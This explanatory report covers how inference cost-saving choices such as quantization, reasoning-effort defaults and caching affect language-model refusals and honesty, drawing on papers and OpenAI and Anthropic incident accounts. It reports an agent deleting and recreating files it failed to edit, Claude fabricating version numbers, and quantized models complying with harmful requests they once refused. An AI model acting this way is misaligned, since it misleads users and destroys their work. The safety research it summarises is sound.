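# How cost-saving choices in running AI models affect their alignment

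## What does it cost to run a language model, and which savings can change its behaviour?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A company trains the model before releasing it, then has to run it every time somebody sends a request, which engineers call running inference. According to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), total spending on inference is comparable to the cost of training, and in some cases higher. Companies reduce this spending by storing a model's numbers less precisely, training smaller copies, using a small helper model to draft the text, sending easy requests to cheaper models or limiting how long a model reasons. Some of these choices also affect which requests a model refuses, how closely it follows instructions and whether it reports truthfully on its own work, though most people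 in the industry treat them as engineering.

### How a model produces text

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. To produce one token, the chip combines the weights with the text so far in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all the texts it might write.

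A language model responds to a prompt in two phases, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes as having opposite bottlenecks. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, and its calculation speed is the limit. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 1,000-token prompt can go through in one pass, while a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 passes.

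Every token also leaves behind intermediate results, its keys and values, which the model consults when it produces later tokens. The software stores them in the KV cache so that it need not reprocess the earlier text at each step. At 16-bit precision, the cache for one conversation takes up

2 × L × h × d × n × 2 bytes,

where L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value heads in each layer (units that keep their own keys and values), d the length of each head's vectors and n the number of tokens. The first 2 counts keys and values separately, and the last is the number of bytes per number. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh get 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000.

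### Why memory sets much of the cost

In an ordinary (dense) model, the chip must read every weight from memory on each decode pass. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB, and at 4 bits it needs 35 GB. The H100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA, holds 80 GB and reads 3.35 TB per second. At that rate, reading the 16-bit weights once takes about 42 milliseconds, which limits a single memory system to about 24 tokens per second. Reading the 4-bit weights takes about 10 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 96 tokens per second.

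The arithmetic is much faster, at about 0.14 milliseconds per token. Each token requires roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total, and an H100 can do about 990 trillion per second at 16 bits. With one user on the 16-bit model, the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

Batching is the standard remedy. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them for many users' requests before fetching them again. Erdil gives the time per token, for a dense model and short conversations, as the larger of two quantities:

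time per token = max( p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C ),

where p is the number of bytes per weight, N the number of weights, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch and C the operations the chip can do per second. The left-hand term is the time for reading the weights, and the right-hand term is the time for arithmetic. Dividing the result by b gives the chip time that each token costs.

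On an H100, the two terms are equal at a batch of about 300. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent Erdil assumes, a million tokens would cost about $23 with a single user and about 8 cents in a batch of 300. Splitting the model over two chips halves the wait but doubles the rent, so the cost per token stays the same. Beyond a batch of 300, adding users makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token. Real services charge well above this minimum, partly because customers also pay for speed. Erdil cites a provider that charged 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second.

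Providers often cannot fill a batch that far because the KV cache takes up too much memory. Users can share the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. Two H100s holding the 16-bit model have 20 GB left, enough for about 15 conversations of 4,000 tokens. One H100 holding the 4-bit version has 45 GB left, enough for about 33. Each chip can therefore serve more than four times as many people with the 4-bit version, which is much of the appeal of lower precision. A single conversation of 128,000 tokens would fill nearly all of that 45 GB, which gives companies a reason to shrink the cache or shorten the history.

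The same pattern holds on newer hardware, though the numbers differ. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyses Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB, which the rack reads in under a millisecond. If each person sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens, larger batches keep lowering the cost until about 870 people share the rack. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the cost stops falling at about 130 people.

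Prices partly reflect these costs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed tokens that a model wrote at five times the price of tokens it read, and input whose computation OpenAI had already stored at 90 to 95% less than fresh input. GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive flagship listed, cost 100 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to costs, but with a 100-fold range, the choice of model still makes a large financial difference.

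### Savings that should leave the output alone

Some savings are meant to leave the output distribution unchanged. Batching is one, and so is load balancing, which spreads requests over identical copies of a model according to spare capacity. Prompt caching stores the results for the opening of a prompt, such as a long set of standing instructions, and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. Engineers also rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip, so that the same mathematics takes less time.

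The exact form of speculative decoding also preserves the main model's output distribution. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI thinks that most major providers use it, and estimates that it raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. As OpenAI describes them, most of the inference savings in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) also preserve the model's output, which is a reason not to suspect all efficiency work of changing behaviour.

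Mathematically equivalent calculations can still give different results on a chip. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on how many requests share the batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether changing the batch condition can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. With three small models, automatic scoring found that it changed the safety label on 0.51% of the safety prompts. Most of those changes were scoring errors, such as a refusal in different words. Manual review of 63 candidates left 17 real changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a larger set of 15 models, 159 answers went from compliance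 to refusal and 81 went the other way, so there was no general drift towards harm. Kadadekar also re-ran 55 suspect cases with kernels that give the same result at any batch size. Standard software had reproduced 22 of the changes, but these kernels reproduced none, so engineers can remove the effect.

### Savings that alter the model slightly

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, rounding each one to the nearest of a small set of allowed values. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Engineers can quantize the weights, the KV cache or both. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers from a trained model. One pattern that suits current chips drops two out of every four weights. Lossy decoding loosens the check in speculative decoding, so the system keeps some draft tokens that the exact rule would reject.

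Engineers who use these methods expect the output to stay close to the original, and it often does. Patel and Singh describe one popular technique, GPTQ, as cutting weights to three or four bits "with minimal accuracy loss". But accuracy is a poor guide to refusals. No theorem guarantees that the two change together, so someone has to measure refusals separately.

### Savings that change which model answers, or how much it thinks and remembers

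Nobody expects the same output after one of these changes, only an answer good enough for the request.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Companies can use it to make a cheaper tier, which is one model in a family sold at different sizes and prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, has three tiers: Sol, Terra and Luna. Routing automatically chooses which model answers a request. (Engineers also use the word for load balancing, which spreads requests across copies of the same model.) Fallback switches a request to another model because of a usage limit, an outage or a safety flag.

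Two other methods leave the model unchanged but reduce its reasoning or its context. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. The model thinks by writing text called a chain of thought, and each token of it requires a decode pass, like any other token. Context compaction replaces a long conversation history with a shorter summary. This shrinks the KV cache, but the model can no longer use anything the summary leaves out.

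These groups overlap. "KV-cache compression" can mean rounding the stored numbers, which alters the model slightly, or discarding some of them, which is more like removing part of the context. Savings also differ in whether they are made before or after safety testing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 for efficiency as well as for success at its tasks, so that it would complete them more directly. The safety tests covered this saving because it was already in the weights when they began. Quantization can be applied after the tests, which then don't cover its effects.

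### What a safety test covers

"Alignment" has several definitions, some incompatible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that much current research uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A fuller definition would include a system's goals and values, but scientists do not yet know what goals or values, if any, today's models have.

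It is more useful to define alignment as how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching, and to treat ability separately. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) shows a problem with the behavioural reading: if an aligned system is one that reliably does what people want, then aligning it amounts to making it better at its tasks. Any accuracy lost to compression would then count as lost alignment by definition. With the two kept separate, a quantized model has become less able if it gets more sums wrong and less aligned if it says it ran a test when it did not, though real cases will not always be this easy to classify.

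A safety evaluation tests a model for harmful or unintended behaviour. It may check how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals) or whether it deceives. Labs publish many of the results in a system card, a document released with the model that covers its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

Such a test involves sending prompts to one particular system and grading the responses. The results depend on the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several of them. OpenAI tested the models for disallowed content without the system-level safeguards used in production. It also replayed past conversations to forecast behaviour after release, but only with Sol. From these replays, it estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's conversation turns would violate its harassment policy.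 That estimate may be good for Sol, but customers can't use it to predict Luna's behaviour.

The same reasoning applies within one model. The served configuration is the exact combination of weights, numerical precision, settings and software that answers users' requests. If it differs from the configuration the lab tested, the test results carry over only if there is some reason to think the behaviour stayed the same. For exact speculative decoding, the reason is a mathematical proof that the output distribution is unchanged. For quantization, the usual reason is that the average error is small. This is a weaker reason, because even a small error can change whether the model refuses a request if the model was close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

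Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, show how an average can miss this. They quantized the KV cache of eleven open models, but not the weights. They then counted how many of the requests each model had originally refused it now complied with, and compared that with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text on average (lower is better). At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had refused before.

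Other models behaved differently. Gemma-2-9B kept refusing even at 3 bits. Qwen-2.5-7B broke down at 6 bits, but its perplexity soared at the same time, so even a basic perplexity check would have caught the failure. Xu and colleagues found no bit-width that was safe for every model. Kadadekar studied batching, which has far milder effects, and gives much the same advice: test refusals on the exact system that will serve users.

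### The claim about cost and alignment

One might conclude from these results that engineers settle alignment questions through cost decisions without treating them as alignment questions. That would be right only if the changes alter behaviour in ways that matter for alignment and nobody checks whether they do.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Mistral-7B lost refusals, but *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that compression can also raise safety scores. It compares compression methods on models that write out a chain of thought. Quantized models stayed closest to the originals on both safety and reasoning, followed by pruned models and then those with a compressed KV cache. KV-cache compression produced the largest apparent gains in safety but also the worst damage to reasoning. One possible explanation is that a badly degraded model cannot give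 a useful answer to a harmful request, and is scored as safe for that reason.

It is harder to tell from outside whether anybody checks. Xu and colleagues report that researchers judge methods for compressing the KV cache almost entirely on perplexity, accuracy and speed. Kadadekar finds that people who work on serving systems report throughput and memory, people who work on alignment report refusals and jailbreaks, and very few measure both in one experiment. In an engineering post, OpenAI lists intelligence, latency, availability and reliability as things it wants to preserve while it cuts costs, but not safety behaviour. Such a post is weak evidence of what a company tests, though, and the habits of academic researchers are not much better evidence. A lab could run its full set of safety evaluations on every configuration it serves without publishing the fact. It could also measure a small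 drop in refusals and decide to accept it. That might be a bad decision, but it would fall outside the claim, which is about decisions people make without realising it.

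## How do labs decide on efficiency changes, and what do they check first?

Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts that partly describe how they make efficiency changes. They tested speed and ability first, but several faults still reached customers, and customer complaints revealed most of them. Neither company mentions running a safety evaluation on any of these changes, though an evaluation would probably have found nothing in some cases.

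### OpenAI's savings on GPT-5.6

On July 29, 2026, about three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained how it had made the models cheaper to run. It said it wanted to get more output from the same hardware without making the service less capable, slower or less dependable. Demand was growing faster than capacity, so a saving on each request also let the company serve more people.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the efficiency work itself, through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It rewrote OpenAI's production kernels, and this and other kernel improvements cut the total cost of serving by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model for speculative decoding, then launched the training run and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. The better draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI also used Sol to spread requests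 more evenly across machines and to choose settings such as batching for each kind of workload. Engineers had previously relied on rules of thumb for these settings because there were too many combinations to try.

OpenAI says it uses tools such as FpSan, an open-source program, to help check that the kernels Sol writes are correct. For inference changes in general, its engineers measure behaviour in production, make changes and "verify that they improve the whole system rather than an isolated benchmark". OpenAI doesn't mention testing refusals, honesty or any other part of alignment after a change. It also doesn't say whether a person reviewed each kernel before it went into service.

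For the kernels, though, a correctness check should catch most of the problems an alignment test would. If a new kernel does the same mathematics, the model should refuse the same requests, apart from the small rounding effects that Kadadekar measured. With exact speculative decoding, a poor draft model only slows the system. An alignment test would mainly be useful here as a second way to catch errors.

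This argument is weaker for the software around the model, which OpenAI also changed to save tokens. OpenAI limits the output of each tool to 10,000 tokens unless the model requests a different limit, and it reveals some tools only when the model needs them. Both measures change what the model reads, so they could change its behaviour even if the kernels are correct. For instance, a coding agent that saw only part of a test log might wrongly report that every test had passed, though OpenAI gives no sign that this happens.

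### Complaints about Codex in 2025

Load balancing should not change the output either, as long as every machine runs the model equally well. OpenAI found an exception in October 2025, when it investigated complaints that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that the team had seen no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use of Codex or in the main product metrics.

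The team moved all OpenAI employees to the setup that customers used. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches for introducing a change gradually or turning it off, and planned to remove 80 more. Engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware, successive versions of Codex, and two months of changes to its prompts. They also trained statistical models to find which aspects of a request, such as the hardware or the time of day, were associated with users staying or leaving.

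They found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they took it out of service. Accuracy fell as a session went through more rounds of context compaction. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The team also found that when the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and recreated it. An interruption between the two steps could leave the user without the file. The team treated this as a product quality problem, though many people would call it a safety problem. They planned to train the behaviour out of future models and, in the meantime, to limit risky sequences of edits. Engineers may therefore deal with some alignment problems without calling them that.

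### Three changes to Claude Code

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on April 23, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three separate changes. The changes also affected two related products, but not developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (the API).

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with reasoning effort set to high by default. Some users complained that the model used too many tokens and occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company accepted that tradeoff. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, later defended medium effort on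 the forum Hacker News as "a sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve for most users". A dialog box told users about the change and let them opt out.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the high default on April 7 and later called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had correctly predicted a small loss of ability from its tests but misjudged whether users would accept it.

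The caching change of March 26 went wrong because of a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit are available to the model on later turns. Prompt caching avoids processing this history again on every turn, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity, so if a user returned after more than an hour, the model had to process the whole history again. Cherny gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, where a single new message would use up a significant part of the user's limit. Anthropic therefore decided to delete the older reasoning once, when the user resumed such a session.

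Instead, the software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working but increasingly had no record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also kept changing the earlier text, so the cached results no longer matched it. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their limits unusually fast, in which case a change meant to save tokens used more of them.

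The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public versions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. They later ran Anthropic's automated code reviewer on the original change. With enough of the surrounding code provided, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

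The Claude Code team already had alerts for a low cache hit rate, which raises costs. In February, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a team member saying that they declare an incident if the rate falls too low (Willison, 2026). Anthropic doesn't say whether the bug set off those alerts. It mentions no comparable alert for changes in the model's behaviour, which are much harder to measure.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. The extra text helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before a user's request. The instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls, and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Before adding it, Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations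 it ran.

Engineers discovered the effect of this instruction while investigating the earlier complaints. They removed lines from the system prompt and used a broader set of evaluations to measure what each line did. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed it on April 20, four days after introducing it.

It is hard to tell how serious a 3% drop on one unnamed evaluation was. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Kennedy's team counted defects, security problems and completed tasks, but Nolan gives no details of its method. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

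### Lost ability or lost alignment?

Anthropic describes the damage as a loss of intelligence or quality, but some of the complaints sound more like a loss of alignment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun to read less before editing files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, adds that Laurenzo found Claude more often stopped too early, avoided responsibility and asked for permission it did not need.

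Anthropic's three changes can't explain all of this, because Laurenzo dated the start of the shift to late February, and the first change came on March 4. Cherny replied that part of the apparent fall in reasoning came from a display change that kept reasoning out of stored transcripts without reducing it. He also pointed to adaptive thinking, which Anthropic had made the default on February 9. This setting lets the model decide how long to think on each turn.

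Further feedback soon gave some support to the idea that adaptive thinking was at fault. Cherny read five transcripts from one user and found that Claude had fabricated details, including a version number and a list of software packages. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns with fabricated details, even though the effort setting was high, while its answers on turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts are too few to show how common this was. But alignment tests should measure behaviour like inventing a version number instead of looking it up, which a test of whether the final code works could easily miss.

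These cases only partly fit the idea that engineers settle alignment questions through cost decisions without noticing. Anthropic knew that lower effort would make Claude somewhat less capable, and the caching bug was an accident. The length limit fits best, because Anthropic chose it to reduce output and didn't test broadly enough to catch its effect. But the effect Anthropic measured was on coding quality, and it does not report whether shorter answers left out warnings or reports of failures.

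### The checks Anthropic promised

Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, much as OpenAI's staff had done with Codex in 2025. It would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also said it had built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and had written guidance to keep changes meant for one model from affecting others. It would give the automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. Any change that "could trade off against intelligence" would go through a trial period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual release.

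Anthropic doesn't present any of these as a safety check. The company doesn't list what is in the broad set of evaluations, so it might include tests of honesty or refusals. But the strictest treatment is for changes that might make the model less intelligent. Suppose a new instruction made Claude less likely to mention a failed test but didn't affect the code it wrote. Because this is a prompt change, it would go through the broad evaluations, but they would catch the problem only if one of them compared Claude's report with what had happened.

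### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

Anthropic made this statement in the same post where it explained that it had deliberately lowered the default effort. The two are consistent if "model" means the trained weights. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, published on Anthropic's website, Lydia Hallie (2026) explains that choosing a model means choosing a fixed set of weights, while effort controls how much work Claude does on a request, including how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Anthropic sets the default effort in what it calls "the product layer" and sends the value with each request, so the weights are the same at medium effort as at high.

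The word "intentionally" also matters, because Anthropic expected most users to benefit from shorter waits and usage limits that lasted longer. On that view, it intended to improve the product and accepted a small loss of intelligence in exchange. Nolan reports a narrower assurance from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company does not degrade its models to better serve demand.

I think a customer could reasonably find the statement misleading all the same.

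Customers receive the whole served configuration, including the effort setting, and Anthropic had made that configuration less capable. Claude Code users could switch back to high effort, but according to Nolan's April 14 report, Pro subscribers using Cowork or the desktop version of Claude could not.

Many users suspected that the real motive was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic told *Fortune* that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and it had recently suffered outages and tightened usage limits. Cherny mentioned cost as well as latency when he described the effort setting. But using fewer tokens both reduces the load on the company's chips and uses less of the customer's allowance, so a wish to spare either one would have led to the same decision. Anthropic also restored high effort in April, and set the default for Opus 4.7 one step higher still,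 while it was short of capacity, which is some evidence against simple rationing.

### The hidden reasoning setting in GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI changed a similar setting in July 2026 but explained much less about it. After GPT-5.6 launched, some users complained that Sol at its highest reasoning setting used up their allowance much faster than GPT-5.5 had. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* (2026) that Sottiaux admitted the most expensive settings were too easy to select, and that OpenAI began adjusting the defaults. On July 12, Sottiaux announced changes that would make Sol more efficient, with the "exact impact to be quantified and shared" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

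One user then claimed that since release day OpenAI had sharply reduced Sol's "juice" values, the hidden numbers that control how much it thinks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the complaint and a statement from Sottiaux in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* (thezvi, 2026). Sottiaux confirmed that OpenAI "ran some experiments where reasoning efforts were changed" and had since reversed the changes. He said the experiments were meant to find out why Sol was using more of people's allowances than intended.

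Neither the complaint nor Sottiaux's statement gives figures for the change. Sottiaux also didn't say how many people the experiments affected, how long they lasted or what OpenAI tested beforehand. He wrote only that the values had changed. The claim that they fell comes from the user's complaint, though a reduction would fit the purpose Sottiaux gave. Mowshowitz writes that for the first few days, Sol's thinking level was one higher than its setting indicated, so part of any fall since release day may have been a correction. Anyone who tested Sol's ability or safety in those days may also have tested a different configuration from the one they intended.

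Sottiaux announced two other changes in the same message. Inference optimizations would give subscribers about 10% more usage, and OpenAI had cut Sol's context limit in the product from 372,000 tokens back to 272,000 because the larger limit had used up allowances faster than intended. He introduced the list with "No nerfing, only good stuff!" ("Nerfing" is gaming slang for weakening something.) But a smaller context limit reduces how much of a conversation the model can use, and lower effort reduces how much it thinks. Many inference optimizations change neither the context limit nor the amount of thinking.

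A lab could prepare for changes in reasoning effort by testing every level before release. In its preview system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows how performance varies with effort instead of reporting a single score. If its safety tests covered the same range, changing the default level would not put the model in an untested state. Testing in advance helps much less with a fault like Anthropic's caching bug, because nobody planned to run the model in that condition.

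### Who approves a change?

Neither company names the people who sign off on efficiency changes, and no current or former employee appears to have described the process publicly. Cherny wrote that "we evaluated both carefully", referring to adaptive thinking and the lower default effort level, and that his team tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf. The Claude Code team probably made the decision about effort, but he doesn't say whether anyone outside the team had to agree.

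There is even less evidence about OpenAI. Sottiaux announced the experiments on Sol, but he may not have been the person who approved them. The Codex team had removed or planned to remove about 140 feature flags, which suggests that engineers introduce many small changes separately, though some of those flags may have had nothing to do with efficiency. It is not publicly known whether alignment researchers at either company can block an efficiency change, or even whether they hear about it beforehand.

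## Does storing a model at lower precision weaken its safety training?

It can, but the effect depends on the model and on how engineers round its numbers. In experiments on small open models, storing the weights at 8 bits has usually had little effect on how often they refuse harmful requests. At 4 bits, some models refuse far less, some refuse more and many hardly change. Below about 3 bits, most get clearly worse. The usual quality checks miss some of these losses, so an engineer who runs only those checks could weaken a model's refusals without noticing.

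### How quantization works

Software divides each weight w by a number called the scale, s, and rounds the result to a whole number. It saves the whole number and the scale, and the chip multiplies them together when the model runs. In place of the original weight, the model therefore uses

stored value = s × round(w / s).

The difference between the two is the rounding error.

Four bits can represent 16 different whole numbers. A simple scheme uses 15 of them, from −7 to 7, and sets the scale so that the largest weight becomes 7. For the weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.31 and 0.90, the scale is 0.90 / 7, or about 0.129:

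| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Rounded | Stored value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.129 | +0.009 |
| −0.53 | −4.12 | −4 | −0.514 | +0.016 |
| 0.31 | 2.41 | 2 | 0.257 | −0.053 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.900 | 0 |

No error can be larger than half the scale, so these errors are all fairly small. If the 0.90 weight were 4.5 instead, the scale would rise to 4.5 / 7, or about 0.643. Divided by this larger scale, 0.12 becomes 0.19 and 0.31 becomes 0.48, so the outlier causes two of the other three weights to round to zero. The third, −0.53, rounds to −1, which converts back to −0.643.

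Engineers limit this damage by giving each small group of weights, typically 64, its own scale. Each group may also have an offset, which shifts the grid of allowed values when the weights aren't centred on zero. If the scale and offset take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight.

Better methods use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to reduce the error from rounding. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time, and after each step it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the error as possible. AWQ identifies the weights that multiply the layer's largest inputs, because errors in those weights affect the output most. It scales them up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match, which reduces their relative error.

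Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF files instead. These come in grades such as Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit is roughly the number of bits per weight. The files store some parts of the model at higher precision than others.

### Why these methods can overlook refusals

GPTQ and similar methods try to keep each layer's output close to what it was before rounding. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the reconstruction error that such methods minimise as

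error = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²,

where W stands for the layer's weights, X for its inputs and Q for the rounding. The software squares every difference in the output and adds up the results.

This sum doesn't give refusals separate weight. It also depends on the calibration data. Wee and colleagues used 128 samples from a standard collection of Wikipedia text, which contains few harmful requests, if any, so the software has little information about how rounding affects the model's response to one.

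Refusals may also be unusually easy to disturb. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, builds on earlier research which found that a refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of the reply and on a single direction in the model's internal values, meaning one pattern across thousands of numbers. Rounding could shift a model along that direction while barely changing its average output. Kaya's measurements only partly support this. Rounding moved the internal values in the expected way in the two models whose behaviour changed, but also in several versions whose behaviour stayed the same.

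Wee and colleagues rounded both the weights and the layer inputs of several models to 4 bits. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best existing rounding methods lowered average accuracy on 11 general tasks from 68.0% to 65.3%. Accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, fell from 62.6% to 57.5%. The model had scored 50.3% before fine-tuning, so rounding removed about 40% of the gain from fine-tuning. However, SafetyBench partly measures ability, since the model has to pick out the safe answer.

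### When quality holds but refusals fall

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a good quality score could justify skipping the safety tests. Kadadekar ran the same quality and safety tests on 51 configurations of six models from four families, including GGUF files at several grades and 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. The study looked for cases where quality improved or stayed within 2 percentage points of the original while refusals fell by at least 10 points.

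There were nine. The quality column below shows BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. Both columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Quality | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
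| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine cases come from AWQ or GPTQ models, and none come from the 22 GGUF files at Q4_K_M or higher. A language model graded the answers, so Kadadekar checked its grades by having a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, regrade 11,470 of them. The two sets of grades matched on 89.9% of those answers, and all nine cases remained after this check.

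The largest losses are a little suspicious. Rounding rarely improves a model, so a quality gain of more than 8 points suggests that something else about the answers changed too, perhaps their length or format. The quality results for Mistral and the larger Llama model are closer to what an engineer would expect, and those models' refusals fell by 12 to 23 points.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a loss of safety with AWQ as well. It measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, while varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. Under the most damaging setting, the 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B complied with 42.4% of requests, compared with 25.1% for the original under the same attack. In an ordinary test, the original complied with 0.3%. The 4-bit version's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness,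 was only slightly lower than the original's, at 6.51 out of 10 compared with 6.65.

### When little changes, or the model refuses more

Prasad and Pal (2026) found much less damage with AWQ. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, they tested nine models at 16 bits, 8 bits (with GPTQ) and 4 bits (with AWQ). They used six temperature settings; a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations.

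At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mattered more than precision. At high temperatures, vulnerable models often switched between refusing and complying, even when the average rate changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal found that low precision and high temperature mostly did not make each other's effects worse.

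Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, likewise report mostly small changes in English. They tested five methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. On one set of harmful prompts, AWQ changed the attack success rate by −0.7 to +1.3 points. In the worst result, an 8-bit method called SmoothQuant left Gemma 7B producing only invalid or irrelevant text.

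The choice of model can matter far more than the choice of precision. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused harmful medical requests. Before quantization, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%. Changing the precision shifted each model's rate by far less than this gap between models. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, which fell from 10.2% to 7.3% at 4 bits.

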